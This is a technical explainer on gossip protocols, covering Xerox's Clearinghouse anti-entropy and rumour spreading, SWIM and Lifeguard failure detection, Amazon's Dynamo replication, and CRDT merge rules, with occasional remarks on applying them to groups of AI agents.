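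Whenever two Clearinghouse servers found that they disagreed, the software also mailed the correct value to every server that held the domain. With 300 servers each making one comparison a night, and each comparison able to trigger 300 messages, one domain could generate 90,000 messages a night. That was far more than the network could carry, and mail, file transfer and name lookup all broke down. Clearinghouse updates travelled through the ordinary mail service, which discarded messages when its queues overflowed, so the repair traffic probably caused some of the losses that anti-entropy was meant to repair.

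Demers and colleagues disabled the remailing step, but their analysis showed that the comparisons alone would still overload a few critical links.

### Making the comparisons cheaper

Two servers that run anti-entropy usually agree on nearly everything, so sending a whole database across the network to find one difference is wasteful. Instead, each server can keep a checksum, a short number computed from the contents of its database. Two servers compare checksums first, and compare the full databases only if the checksums differ. But in a large group some recent update is nearly always still spreading, so the checksums of two servers rarely match.

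To get round this, each server also keeps a list of recent updates. Suppose an update normally reaches every server within an hour. Two servers exchange everything that changed in the last two hours, apply it, and then compare checksums. Older updates should already have reached every server, so the checksums nearly always match, and the servers send only about two hours' worth of updates however large the database is.

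The window has to be longer than the time an update takes to spread. If the group grows until spreading takes three hours, most checksum comparisons fail and traffic rises slightly above what it would be without checksums. Demers and colleagues describe an alternative called peel back, which needs no window. The two servers exchange updates from newest to oldest, recompute their checksums as they go, and stop when the checksums match. However, each server has to maintain an extra index of its database, sorted by timestamp.

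Anti-entropy normally runs after another method has reached most servers, so pull suits it much better than push, which is slow to reach the last few.

### How a rumour dies out

Rumour mongering uses fewer resources than anti-entropy because a server sends only its hot updates. But servers eventually stop sending an update, and some may still lack it when the last one stops. The share of servers without the update at that point is called the residue.

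Let s be the share of nodes that lack the update and i the share still spreading it. The remaining nodes have it but have stopped. A call finds an uninformed node with probability s, which adds one more spreader. Otherwise the call is wasted, and the caller then stops with probability 1/k. So

```
ds/dt = − s·i
di/dt =   s·i − (1/k)(1 − s)·i
```

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time:

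```
di/ds = − (k+1)/k + 1/(k·s)
i(s)  =   ((k+1)/k)(1 − s) + (1/k) ln s        (since i is almost 0 when s is almost 1)
```

The spread ends when i returns to zero, which happens at

```
s = e^(−(k+1)(1 − s))
```

For k = 1 the solution is s = 0.20, so about 20% of the nodes never get the update. For k = 2 it is 0.06, and for k = 3 it is 0.02.

Counting calls gives the same answer. Each node that gets the update accounts for the one useful call that informed it and makes k wasted calls on average before it stops. Averaged over the whole group, that is (k+1)(1 − s) calls per node. Each call goes to a random node, so the chance that all of them miss a particular node is e^(−(k+1)(1 − s)), which must equal s, the share left out.

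The same reasoning covers other stopping rules. If m is the average number of updates sent per node, then under push

```
s = e^(−m)
```

The relation holds only if the number of messages sent per node varies little from run to run in a large group. Demers and colleagues saw this low variation in their simulations but did not prove it.

### The thousand-node simulations

Xerox's researchers simulated several rules for when a node should stop spreading an update, using 1,000 nodes. A node using feedback counts only its calls to nodes that already had the update, while a blind node counts every call. The node stops either after k counted calls (a counter) or with probability 1/k after each one (a coin).

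| Method | k | Residue | Updates sent per node | Average delay (rounds) | Delay to last node reached (rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, feedback and counter | 1 | 18% | 1.7 | 11.0 | 16.8 |
| | 2 | 3.7% | 3.3 | 12.1 | 16.9 |
| | 3 | 1.1% | 4.5 | 12.5 | 17.4 |
| | 5 | 0.12% | 6.7 | 12.8 | 17.7 |
| Push, blind with coin | 1 | 96% | 0.04 | 19 | 38 |
| | 2 | 20% | 1.6 | 17 | 33 |
| | 3 | 6.0% | 2.8 | 15 | 32 |
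| | 5 | 0.8% | 4.9 | 13.8 | 32 |
| Pull, feedback and counter | 1 | 3.1% | 2.7 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| | 2 | 0.058% | 4.5 | 10.1 | 15.4 |
| | 3 | 0.0004% | 6.1 | 10.1 | 14.0 |

In every push row, s is close to e^(−m). Blind push at k = 5 and feedback push at k = 3 send similar numbers of updates and each miss about 1% of the nodes, but blind push takes 32 rounds to reach its last node and feedback push takes 17. Blind nodes stop sending even while their calls are still reaching nodes that lack the update, which slows the spread.

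The 96% in the first blind row is correct, though it looks like a misprint. At k = 1 a blind node stops after one call, so the update passes along a single chain that ends at the first node that already has it. By the same arithmetic as the birthday problem, a chain among 1,000 nodes lasts about 40 calls and so reaches 4% of them.

Pull misses far fewer nodes than push for the same traffic. At 4.5 updates per node, push misses about 11 nodes in a thousand and pull misses fewer than one. At k = 3, pull would miss one node about once in 250 updates. These traffic figures exclude pull's requests that return no updates, but Xerox's directory changed often enough to justify those requests.

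These results assume that a node can take any number of calls in a round. If it can take only one, push improves. Late in the spread, about 37% of calls reach a node that is already busy, so the caller doesn't waste an update on it. The residue becomes roughly e^(−1.58m), which at 4.5 updates per node is 0.08% instead of 1.1%. Pull gets worse, though a limit of four calls per round does it little harm, since a node receives five or more calls only about 0.4% of the time. Callers can also try another node after a rejection, which takes little extra work and helps both methods.

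### Why anti-entropy stays as a backup

Once a rumour has died out, rumour mongering cannot revive it, so some nodes may never receive the update. Demers and colleagues therefore recommend running anti-entropy occasionally in the background. As long as every pair of nodes has some chance of meeting, every update eventually reaches every node or is replaced by a newer one.

When anti-entropy finds a node that missed an update, the two nodes can fix their own copies, which is enough if only a few nodes lack it. If half the group lacks it, the system has to redistribute the update, and doing this by mail had overwhelmed the network. Making the update hot again creates far less traffic. If nearly every node already has it, the rumour quickly dies out. If only half do, many nodes begin spreading it at once, and the total traffic is lower than for a new update that starts at one node.

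Nodes can also combine peel back with rumour mongering. Each node keeps its updates in a list, moving those that proved useful to other nodes towards the front and the others towards the back. Two nodes exchange updates in batches from the front of their lists until their checksums match. No update is permanently lost, and after a partition the nodes on each side get the updates they missed without anyone restarting the spread.

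### Deleted entries that come back

None of these procedures can delete an entry on its own. If an administrator removes a printer from one server, the next comparison with a server that still lists it copies the entry back. The merge rule keeps the newer version, but a missing entry has no timestamp, so the servers treat even an outdated copy as newer.

To delete an entry, a server replaces it with a death certificate, a record that the entry was deleted at a certain time. The certificate spreads like any other update and removes older copies of the entry on the servers it reaches. Databases still use these records, now called tombstones. The Riak database's *Object Deletion Reference* describes an object stored on nodes A, B and C. While C is offline, a client deletes the object, and A and B mark it with a tombstone. When C returns, it still has the live object, and the software has to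 determine whether the object or the tombstone is correct.

A group of AI agents would face the same problem if one of them withdrew a mistaken finding. Unless the withdrawal spreads as its own record, an agent that missed it will pass the finding on again.

Death certificates take up space, so servers eventually have to discard them. The safest time is after every server has received the certificate, but one absent server can delay this indefinitely. Demers and colleagues found that in a network of several hundred servers, some server was quite likely to be down or unreachable for hours or even days. A simpler rule is to keep each certificate for a fixed time, such as 30 days, but a server that was away for longer may then bring the deleted entry back from its old copy. The database company Aerospike advises customers to wipe a node's disk before the node rejoins if it has been away for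 longer than its tombstones last.

Dormant death certificates keep the record for much longer in the same space. Every server keeps a certificate for a period τ₁, after which only r randomly chosen servers keep it, for a further period τ₂. If one of these servers meets an old copy of the entry, it wakes the certificate and spreads it to everyone again. Compared with a single period τ on every one of n servers, the same space gives

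```
τ₂ = (τ − τ₁) · n / r
```

With 300 servers, 30 days' worth of space, τ₁ = 15 days and r = 4, the dormant period is 1,125 days, or about three years. The risk that all four servers fail permanently is 1 in 16 over the time in which half of all servers fail.

A woken certificate needs a second timestamp. Suppose someone deletes a printer on 1 March and registers it again on 5 March, and the dormant certificate for the deletion wakes in June. If the server changed the certificate's date to June, the certificate would delete the new registration too. The certificate therefore keeps its 1 March date for deciding which copies to remove, and a separate activation date determines how long it keeps spreading.

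Demers and colleagues warn that this scheme can fail catastrophically in a large enough network. The time an update takes to reach every server grows with the size of the network, but τ₁ does not. Once spreading takes longer than τ₁, most servers discard a certificate before it has reached the last old copies. Those copies then repeatedly reactivate dormant certificates, each of which spreads through the whole network again. The extra traffic slows spreading further, which reactivates still more certificates. To prevent this, the operator has to raise τ₁ as the network grows, which increases the space each server needs.

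### Calling nearby servers more often

Xerox still had to deal with the overloaded links. It had a few tens of servers in Europe and several hundred in North America, with only two links across the Atlantic. When every server picked its partner uniformly at random, those two links together carried about 80 conversations per round, while the average link in the network carried fewer than six.

Demers and colleagues worked out the trade-off between traffic and speed for n servers arranged in a line. If each server calls only its neighbours, traffic per link is constant, but an update needs on the order of n rounds to reach every server. If each server chooses among all the others with equal probability, an update needs only on the order of log n rounds, but traffic per link grows with n. If the chance of calling a server falls with the square of its distance, traffic per link grows only with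 powers of log n, and simulations suggest that convergence time does too.

To adapt the method from a line to a real network, the Xerox researchers had each server list the others in order of distance and call the one at position i with probability proportional to 1/iᵃ, so a larger a favours nearby servers more strongly. They simulated push-pull anti-entropy on the actual layout of Xerox's network, with 250 runs for each setting. The table gives the comparisons per round on an average link and on the transatlantic link to Bushey, in England.

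| Partner choice | Calls a server can take per round | Rounds to reach the last server | Average link | Bushey link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | unlimited | 7.8 | 5.9 | 75.7 |
| a = 1.2 | unlimited | 10.0 | 2.0 | 11.2 |
| a = 2 | unlimited | 13.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Uniform | 1 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 47.5 |
| a = 2 | 1 | 24.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

With a = 2 and no limit on calls, traffic on the Bushey link falls by a factor of more than 30, and convergence takes 1.7 times as long. Counting the extra rounds, the link carries about a twentieth as many comparisons per update. Real Clearinghouse servers could handle only a few connections at once, so their performance probably fell between the two limits in the table.

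By August 1987 Xerox had installed this version of anti-entropy across the whole network. Demers and colleagues reported "dramatic improvements" in network load and database consistency, but the factor of 30 comes from the simulations. Rumour mongering was still only a proposal, and Xerox continued to use direct mail for the initial distribution of updates.

Their simulations also showed that favouring nearby partners is riskier for rumour mongering than for anti-entropy. Push-pull needed only a modest k to reach every server in 200 trials. Push alone needed k = 36 at a = 1.2, and the researchers abandoned the runs with larger a, which had not finished after a night of computing. One cause is a pair of servers that are close to each other and far from the rest. If the chance of calling a server falls with the square of the number of servers at that distance or nearer, two servers facing a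 hundred distant ones make about 99% of their calls to each other. With push, both can then stop spreading an update that started at one of them before any other server gets it. With pull, the pair can miss an update from the main group, because each time one of them calls that group it may reach a server that doesn't have the update yet or has already stopped spreading it.

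## SWIM: finding out which nodes have crashed

A gossiping group needs a way to find dead nodes and remove them from its membership lists, because calls to them are wasted. Traditionally, every node sends every other node a short "I am alive" message, called a heartbeat, once per period, and a node that stays silent for several periods counts as dead. This takes 9,900 messages per period among 100 nodes and about a million among 1,000. Sending all heartbeats to one server reduces the total but overloads the server. Passing them round a ring takes few messages, but detection times become unpredictable when several nodes crash at once. Gossiping them still puts a heavy load on the network, because each message has to carry a counter for every node.

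Das, Gupta and Motivala (2002) traced the overhead of heartbeats to using them both to detect a crash and to tell every node about it. Only one live node has to detect the crash. SWIM, the membership protocol they built at Cornell University, handles the two jobs separately.

Gupta, Chandra and Goldszmidt (2001), in *On Scalable and Efficient Distributed Failure Detectors*, had already worked out the fewest messages any detector can use. If the network drops everything a live node sends during the detection window, that node looks exactly like a crashed one. If the network drops each message with probability p, a node that sends m messages loses all of them with probability pᵐ. At 5% loss, five messages per window keep that probability below one in a million, however large the group is. Their design, which SWIM adopted, sends at most eight times the minimum on average, as long as no more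 than 15% of nodes fail and no more than 15% of messages are lost.

### Ping, then ask others to ping

```
once per period, at every node i:
    pick a node j from the membership list and send it a ping
    if no reply arrives within a short time-out:
        pick k other nodes at random and ask each of them to ping j
        each helper forwards j's reply, if it gets one
    if no reply has arrived by the end of the period, by any route:
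        treat j as failed and tell the group
```

If j doesn't answer, node i asks k helpers to ping j because the path between i and j may be congested while j itself is fine. Sending k more pings along the same path could fail for the same reason. Each period must last at least three network round trips to leave time for these indirect pings. When nothing goes wrong, each node sends one ping and answers one on average, so 100 nodes exchange 200 messages per period.

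Suppose one node out of n has crashed. Each of the others picks it with probability of about 1/n per period, so

```
P(some node pings it in a given period)  =  1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹  ≈  1 − 1/e  =  0.63
expected number of periods               =  1 / 0.63  =  e/(e − 1)  ≈  1.58
```

The expected time to detect a crash doesn't depend on group size, because a larger group has more nodes to check but also more nodes checking. If only a share q_f of the group is alive, the expected number of periods is 1/(1 − e^(−q_f)), which is about 2.5 when half the nodes are dead. The formula measures time from the start of a period. A crash at a random moment takes about half a period longer to detect, or roughly two periods in total when nearly all nodes are alive.

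If nodes pick their targets purely at random, the delay has no upper limit, because the group could by chance keep missing the dead node. In the improved version, each node shuffles its list, works through it in order and then shuffles again. The average delay stays the same, and every live node pings a given target at least once in any 2n − 1 periods.

### How often a live node looks dead

Let q be the probability that the network delivers a message in time. A direct check needs a ping and a reply, so it fails with probability 1 − q² even when the target is alive. A check through a helper needs four messages and a live helper, so it succeeds with probability q_f·q⁴. On average about q_f nodes ping a given target per period. Gupta and colleagues multiply by the expected number of periods until detection, which gives the chance that someone wrongly declares a live node dead within the detection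 time:

```
P(false detection)  ≈  q_f · (1 − q²) · (1 − q_f·q⁴)ᵏ · e^(q_f) / (e^(q_f) − 1)
```

Each extra helper multiplies the chance of a false alarm by 1 − q_f·q⁴, so that chance falls exponentially with the number of helpers, k. The table gives the chance that a single check fails when every node is up.

| Messages lost | No helpers | k = 1 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.08% | 0.0001% |
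| 5% | 9.8% | 1.8% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 19% | 6.5% | 0.8% |

A group of 100 nodes makes 100 checks per period. At 5% message loss, it would wrongly flag about two nodes per period with one helper per check, and one node every 16 periods with three helpers.

These figures assume that message losses are independent. *Failure Detectors and Membership Protocols* (Gupta, 2010) points out that helpers may not solve the problem when messages are being lost near the target, because every route to it passes through the same faulty part of the network.

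### Telling everyone else

In the first version of SWIM, nodes announced failures by network multicast, which is unreliable and which many administrators switch off. In the improved version, nodes attach membership updates to the pings and replies they already send, so the updates spread by gossip without extra messages. Each node forwards an update at most λ·log n times, where λ is a small constant, and sends the least-forwarded updates first when space is short.

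As in push-pull, an informed node makes about two contacts per period. Das and colleagues estimate that after λ·ln n periods, the expected number of nodes that haven't received the news is n^(−(2λ−2)). For 100 nodes, this number is 1 after about 5 periods (λ = 1) and 0.0001 after about 9 (λ = 2).

When a group grows from 100 nodes to 10,000, the time until one node detects a crash stays at about 1.58 periods, while the time until the news reaches every node doubles.

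### Suspicion and incarnation numbers

Chandra and Toueg proved in 1996 that no detector on an unreliable network can both detect every crash and never report a live node as crashed. SWIM eventually detects every crash and is designed to make false reports rare. In the basic protocol, one failed check can remove a healthy node from the group, so Das and colleagues added a waiting period before removal.

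If agent 1 gets no reply from agent 3, it marks agent 3 as suspect and gossips the suspicion, but agent 3 stays on every list and the others keep pinging it. If agent 3 is alive, it gossips a denial when the suspicion reaches it. If no denial reaches agent 1 before a time-out, agent 1 declares agent 3 dead and gossips that.

Suspicions and denials can arrive late and in any order, so nodes need to tell old ones from new ones. Each node has an incarnation number, which only that node can raise, and it does so when a suspicion about itself arrives. The merge rule is

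```
alive, number i      replaces   alive or suspect with a number below i
suspect, number i    replaces   suspect with a number below i, and alive with number i or below
dead                 replaces   everything
```

If the group suspects agent 3 under number 0, agent 3 raises its number to 1 and gossips "alive, 1". Any agent that receives both messages accepts "alive, 1" over "suspect, 0", even if the suspicion arrives later.

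Das and colleagues also let any node that successfully pings a suspect announce that the suspect is alive. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017) note in *Lifeguard* that this doesn't work in practice, because an "alive" message needs a higher number to override the suspicion and only the suspect can supply one. The suspect can therefore clear itself only if it receives the suspicion message and its reply reaches every node that suspects it in time.

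The waiting period reduces mistakes but slows detection, and every later version of the protocol has had to balance speed against accuracy.

### Measurements on a cluster

Das and colleagues tested SWIM on ordinary PCs with a two-second period, one helper and groups of up to about 55 nodes. Each node sent about two messages per period at every group size. The average time to first detection showed no trend with group size and matched the 1.58-period estimate. The median time for news of a crash to reach a node was a few periods and rose slowly with group size. The tests don't show whether either timing result holds for thousands of nodes.

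A harsher test dropped 10% of all packets while 17 processes tried to join a group one after another. The group settled at 2 members with multicast, 4 with gossip, and 12 with gossip and suspicion. The collapse is unsurprising, because the false-alarm formula gives about one false detection per period for 17 nodes with one helper and 10% loss, and without the suspicion step each of these removes a healthy node. Three helpers would have cut that to about one every eight periods, but the paper left other settings for later work.

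### Slow nodes that accuse healthy ones

HashiCorp built SWIM into Consul, its tool for finding and monitoring services. Some customers then saw healthy machines drop out of their groups, and Dadgar and colleagues at HashiCorp traced this to other machines that were merely slow.

Say node A is short of processor time. It pings B, and B replies at once, but A doesn't process the reply before its time-out. The helpers' replies are stuck in the same queue. A marks B as suspect and gossips this to the group. B sends a refutation, but that joins the queue too. When A's timer runs out, A tells the whole group that B is dead. If this keeps happening, the group repeatedly marks B dead and then alive again, which is called flapping, and may move B's work elsewhere each time. Engineers have debugged this problem on web servers hit by bursts of traffic, machines under a denial-of-service attack and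 overloaded video-processing servers.

To reproduce this, they ran Consul on 100 single-core cloud machines and overloaded 1 to 32 of them with computation for five minutes. One overloaded machine was enough to cause some false failure reports. When four were overloaded, healthy machines wrongly recorded other healthy machines as failed hundreds of times.

### Lifeguard

Their remedy, Lifeguard, has each node consider whether it is the one at fault. It has three parts.

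Each node keeps a health counter h that runs from 0 to 8. It goes up when a check fails or when the node has to deny a suspicion about itself, and down when a check succeeds. Helpers send a "no reply yet" message when the target doesn't answer them. If those messages don't arrive either, the trouble is probably at the node that asked, so its counter goes up again. A node with a high counter checks others less often and waits longer for replies.

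The suspicion time-out starts long and shrinks as other nodes independently report the same suspicion. If the target really is dead, these reports arrive quickly. If a slow node wrongly suspects a healthy one, no other nodes report the same suspicion, so the time-out stays long and the slow node has time to find the denial in its queue.

```
probe interval      =  1 s   × (h + 1)
probe time-out      =  0.5 s × (h + 1)

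suspicion time-out  =  max( Min,  Max − (Max − Min) · log(C + 1) / log(K + 1) )
    Min = α · log₁₀(n) · probe interval        Max = β · Min
    C = independent suspicions received since the node's own      K = 3
```

Finally, any node that pings a suspect includes the suspicion in the ping, so that the denial can start sooner.

The Lifeguard tests used 128 Consul nodes on one large machine, with message handling paused on 1 to 32 of them at a time, for between 0.1 and 33 seconds, over thousands of runs. Unmodified SWIM produced 339,002 false accusations and Lifeguard produced 5,193. In nearly all of these, a paused node had wrongly recorded another node as failed. The more serious cases, in which a healthy node recorded another healthy node as failed, fell from 1,326 with SWIM to 25 with Lifeguard. Used alone, the shrinking time-out removed 97% of all false accusations. Lifeguard sent 11%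 more messages than unmodified SWIM but 2% fewer bytes.

The parameters α and β set the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Detection time in the table is the time from the start of a pause until some node declares the paused node failed.

| Setting | Median detection time | False accusations, against SWIM | Between healthy nodes, against SWIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIM, fixed time-out (α = 5) | 12.4 s | 100% | 100% |
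| Lifeguard, α = 5, β = 6 | 12.4 s | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Lifeguard, α = 4, β = 6 | 10.3 s | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Lifeguard, α = 2, β = 6 | 6.8 s | 24% | 14% |
| Lifeguard, α = 2, β = 2 | 6.6 s | 98% | 31% |

At α = 5, the slowdown appears in the slowest cases, where the 99.9th percentile of detection time rises from 19.4 to 21.2 seconds. HashiCorp made α = 4 the default, according to its paper *Making Gossip More Robust with Lifeguard*.

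Some false accusations remained in HashiCorp's own tests of Lifeguard, so the Serf documentation page *Gossip Protocol* overstates the result when it claims that Lifeguard "completely resolves" the problem of slow nodes. Those tests also covered pauses, not lasting packet loss. *Stable and Consistent Membership at Scale with Rapid* (2018) describes an outside test of HashiCorp's library with 1,000 processes, 1% of which lost 80% of their packets. The library resisted removing the faulty processes, its membership lists became unstable over time, and different processes held different lists for long periods. ZooKeeper, which keeps its records on a small set of central servers, was also unstable in this test, so gossip is not the only cause.

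A deeper limit is that all these systems infer a crash from missing messages. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) makes this point about SWIM and the accrual detector in the Cassandra database, which outputs a rising suspicion score instead of a yes or no. The same limit applies to central monitors such as the one in Kubernetes, the standard system for running software on clusters. Kubernetes waits 40 seconds before it declares a machine unreachable and by default another 300 before it evicts the machine's work. During that time, a machine that has only lost its connection may still be running that work.

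### Who runs it now

HashiCorp's *memberlist* (2026) is an open-source library that implements SWIM with Lifeguard. Its latest listed release was in July 2026, and 1,666 other published packages import it. HashiCorp uses it in Consul, the scheduler Nomad and the cluster tool Serf. The company said in its Lifeguard announcement that these tools ran on millions of machines, with more than 10,000 nodes in some data centres. Uber built its own SWIM implementation, Ringpop. *Snow* (2025), a broadcast protocol for cloud systems, bases its health checks on SWIM and Lifeguard but spreads the results by its own method instead of gossip.

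HashiCorp's library also brings back some techniques from Xerox's work. It periodically runs anti-entropy on the membership lists, which speeds recovery after a partition. It keeps records of dead nodes for a while, much like death certificates, whereas the original SWIM deletes them at once. It also sends gossip more often than it pings. Where users need one agreed list, Consul adds a consensus algorithm among a few servers on top of the gossip.

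### A crash among 100 agents

Take 100 agents with the settings in HashiCorp's *Gossip parameters for Consul agent configuration files*: one check per second, a half-second time-out, gossip to three peers every 200 milliseconds, and α = 4. Choose three helpers and β = 6. The suspicion time-out then starts at 48 seconds and falls to 28, 16 and finally 8 as supporting reports arrive. On average:

```
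 0 s    agent 37 crashes
 2 s    the first agent's check has failed, and it marks agent 37 as suspect
 3 s    gossip has carried the suspicion to everyone (about five gossip rounds)
 6 s    three more agents have checked agent 37 and reported the same
10 s    the first agent's 8-second timer runs out, and it declares agent 37 dead
11 s    every agent has removed it
```

For the Lifeguard tests, with 128 nodes and α = 5, the same calculation gives about 12.5 seconds before a crashed node is declared dead, close to the measured 12.4. Without the suspicion step, the other agents would have removed agent 37 after about three seconds, so the step improves accuracy but delays removal by eight seconds. With Consul's settings for long-distance networks (a check every five seconds and a multiplier of 6), the declaration would take about 70 seconds.

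Suppose agent 12 is healthy but spends 60 seconds on a long computation, and cannot answer pings in the meantime because the same program does both. The others suspect it after two seconds and remove it after about ten. When it finishes fifty seconds later, it announces under a higher incarnation number that it is alive and rejoins the group, but another agent may have redone its work by then. Lifeguard does not prevent this, because the three supporting reports come from agents that also got no reply, and those reports shorten the time-out to its minimum. Dadgar and colleagues counted the removal of a paused node as a correct detection, so their figures for false accusations leave such cases out.

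Agent 12 may also misjudge others. If it computes in bursts of ten seconds, it can miss agent 40's reply during one burst and agent 40's denial during the next. With a fixed 8-second time-out, it would then tell the group that agent 40 is dead. Lifeguard gives agent 12 a total of 48 seconds to read the denial, because no other agent supports its suspicion.

*A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI* cites SWIM's constant detection time as a reason to use gossip among agents. This holds only if every agent answers pings promptly, which a language-model agent in the middle of a long step may not do. A small separate program can answer for the agent, but its replies show only that the program is running, so an agent stuck in a loop would pass every check. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026) therefore reports an agent's health and task state separately from whether its process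 is alive, though it sends these reports to a central orchestrator. Habiba and Khan suggest that agents gossip state changes such as "Entering busy mode". Peers could then give a busy agent more time to reply, but they would take longer to notice if it crashed while busy.

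## Amazon's Dynamo: staying available through a partition

The engineers who built Dynamo, an in-house Amazon database, expected an unreachable server to come back, so they had the other servers cover for it and keep its place in the group, whereas SWIM drops a node that stops answering. Dynamo stored shopping carts, among other things, and customers had to be able to add items even when servers were down or a network fault had cut off a data centre. *Amazon's Dynamo* (DeCandia, Hastorun and colleagues, 2007) describes the design and the lessons from running it. Three later databases, Cassandra, Riak and Voldemort, grew out of that paper, according to the blog post *Dynamo* (2026).

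### What gossip does in Dynamo

Dynamo is a standard example of gossip at work, but gossip carries only its map of the servers. Customers' data travels by other routes.

Dynamo stores each object, such as a cart, under a key. It converts the key into a position on a ring of numbers, and each server owns several positions on the same ring. The first N different servers clockwise from the key's position hold copies of the object, where N is usually 3, and the servers after them act as stand-ins. To find a cart, a server needs a list of all the servers and the positions each one owns.

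Gossip keeps this map current. An administrator adds or removes a server by sending a command to any one server. Once a second, each server contacts a random peer, and the two update each other's records of members and positions. This is push-pull with a fan-out of one, so by the push-pull formula a change should reach 200 servers in seven or eight seconds. Each server can then send a request straight to the right place without asking a central directory. All the servers eventually compare records with a few well-known ones, which keeps newly added servers from forming separate groups.

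| Job | Mechanism | Gossip? |
|---|---|---|
| Record which servers belong to the group | An administrator's command, then random exchanges | Yes |
| Record which server holds which keys | The same random exchanges | Yes |
| Read or write an object | One server contacts the key's servers directly | No |
| Notice that a server is down | Each server goes by its own unanswered requests | No, though early versions used gossip |
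| Deliver updates that a server missed | A stand-in sends them directly | No |
| Find remaining differences between copies | Servers that hold the same keys compare hashes | Anti-entropy, but only among those few servers |

Amazon dropped gossip-based failure detection from Dynamo because a server needs to detect only whether it can reach the peers it is trying to use. The paper's summary table still lists failure detection under gossip, which may explain some of the confusion. If server A's requests to B go unanswered, A uses another server and retries B periodically, even if C can still reach B. Only an administrator can permanently remove a server, so a false alarm diverts requests but doesn't cause the group to move B's data elsewhere. The drawback is that each server has to discover every outage for itself.

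### One cart in a split network

Suppose a cart contains a book and a lamp, and servers A, B and C each hold a copy of it (N = 3). Many Amazon services required two servers to answer each read (R = 2) and two to confirm each write (W = 2). Because R + W is greater than N, any two servers that answer a read include at least one that confirmed the latest write.

A network fault now separates A, D and E from B, C and F, but the customer's requests can still reach both sides. The customer removes the lamp, and the request arrives at A. A strict rule requiring confirmation from two of A, B and C would reject this write, because A can reach neither B nor C. Dynamo instead uses a sloppy quorum, which counts the first three reachable servers on the key's list. A stores the new cart and sends it to D and E, and the write succeeds once one of them confirms. D's copy carries a hint that it belongs to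 B, and E's copy carries a hint that it belongs to C.

The customer then adds a mug, and the request reaches B, which still has the old cart with the lamp. B adds the mug and sends the result to C and F, and F's copy carries a hint that it belongs to A. Both requests have succeeded, but no server on B's side has a record of the removal. The condition R + W > N guarantees a fresh read only while the key's three regular servers handle its reads and writes.

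Dynamo attaches a vector clock to each version of an object so that it can compare versions. The clock lists a counter for each server that has handled a write to the object, and a server raises its counter with each write it handles.

```
before the split              book, lamp           [A:2]
A's side removes the lamp     book                 [A:3]
B's side adds a mug           book, lamp, mug      [A:2, B:1]
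```

One version replaces another if none of its counters is lower. The cart with clock [A:3] replaces the one with [A:2]. But [A:3] is ahead on A's counter and [A:2, B:1] is ahead on B's, so the two sides made their changes independently, and Dynamo keeps both versions. Xerox's Clearinghouse would have kept the version with the later timestamp and silently lost the other change. Amazon also offered that simpler rule, and its service for storing customers' session information used it.

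When the link returns, the stand-ins deliver their copies. D sends its cart to B, E to C and F to A, a step that DeCandia and colleagues call hinted handoff. All three regular servers now hold both versions. The next read returns both to the cart software, which merges them and writes the result back. If A handles that write, the merged cart gets the clock [A:4, B:1] and replaces both earlier versions.

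A stand-in may fail before it delivers its copies, so Dynamo also runs anti-entropy in the background. For each range of keys, a server keeps a Merkle tree. Each leaf is a hash, a short number computed from one object, and each parent is a hash of its children. Two servers first compare the top hashes of their trees. If those match, so do all their objects in that range. Otherwise they compare the next level down and follow only the branches that differ. With a million objects and two branches at each point, finding a single difference takes about 20 steps and 41 hashes from each server. The Clearinghouse's single checksum could show that two databases differed, but not where.

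Repair traffic slowed down customers' requests in Amazon's early production systems, a smaller version of the problem at Xerox. Handoffs slowed them too. The engineers added a controller that monitors how fast those requests run and allows background work only when there is spare capacity.

### Why the lamp comes back

The cart software merges two versions by taking their union, which keeps every item that appears in either. The union of "book" and "book, lamp, mug" is "book, lamp, mug", so the lamp that the customer removed reappears. DeCandia and colleagues acknowledge that deleted items can come back, though the merge never loses an added item.

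The union treats an item the customer removed the same as one that was never there. Comparing the new carts with the one from before the split would show that the lamp had been removed, because it is in the old cart and missing from one of the new ones. But servers may discard an old version once a newer one replaces it. Xerox had the same problem with deleted directory entries and solved it with death certificates.

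This trade is sensible for a shop, because the customer can delete the lamp again, while a rejected addition may lose the shop a sale. It would be dangerous for a list of permissions. If AI agents merged their permission lists by union after a partition, they could restore a permission that someone had revoked.

### Merge rules that always converge

All copies of the cart do end up the same, even though the result is wrong. Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues (2011), in *A comprehensive study of Convergent and Commutative Replicated Data Types*, set out conditions that guarantee this kind of agreement. The merge rule needs three properties, each of which deals with something that can happen to messages in a gossip network:

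```
commutative    merge(x, y) = merge(y, x)
               messages may arrive in any order

associative    merge(merge(x, y), z) = merge(x, merge(y, z))
               news may arrive directly or already merged with other news

idempotent     merge(x, x) = x
               the same message may arrive many times
```

Taking the larger of two numbers and taking the union of two sets both have all three properties. Addition is not idempotent, because a repeated message counts twice. Averaging is not associative. Averaging 8 with 4 and then with 0 gives 3, but averaging 4 with 0 and then with 8 gives 5.

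Every update must also turn a state x into a state y with x ≤ y, where x ≤ y means that merge(x, y) = y. Removing the lamp breaks this condition when carts are merged by union, because the cart without the lamp is smaller than the cart with it. Merging with an older copy that still contains the lamp therefore undoes the removal.

Finally, every update has to reach every live node by some route, which gossip can provide. A node's state is then the merge of all the updates it has received, regardless of their order, grouping or repetition, so two nodes that have received the same updates hold the same state. In a shorter paper, *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2011), the same researchers note that this holds even if all but one of the nodes crash, and that it requires no consensus.

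They named data structures that meet such conditions conflict-free replicated data types, or CRDTs. In a later article, also called *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, Preguiça, Baquero and Shapiro (2018) define CRDTs as data types in which any copy can change without coordinating with the others, and any two copies that have received the same updates reach the same state.

The guarantee does not cover Byzantine failures. If a node sends a false counter value of a billion and the merge rule keeps the larger number, the false value spreads to every copy, and no smaller number can replace it. Dynamo has the same weakness because Amazon designed it for trusted servers and left out authentication.

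Suppose two agents keep a shared count of finished tasks, and each finishes one. If each stores a single number and the merge keeps the larger, both end with 1 instead of 2. If the merge adds the numbers, a repeated message makes the total too high. Both problems are solved if each agent has its own entry in the counter and raises only that one. The merge then takes the larger value for each entry, and the total is the sum of the entries.

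```
agent 1 finishes a task      agent 1 holds [1, 0]
agent 2 finishes a task      agent 2 holds [0, 1]
they exchange                both hold [1, 1]      total 2
a message arrives again      both hold [1, 1]      total 2
```

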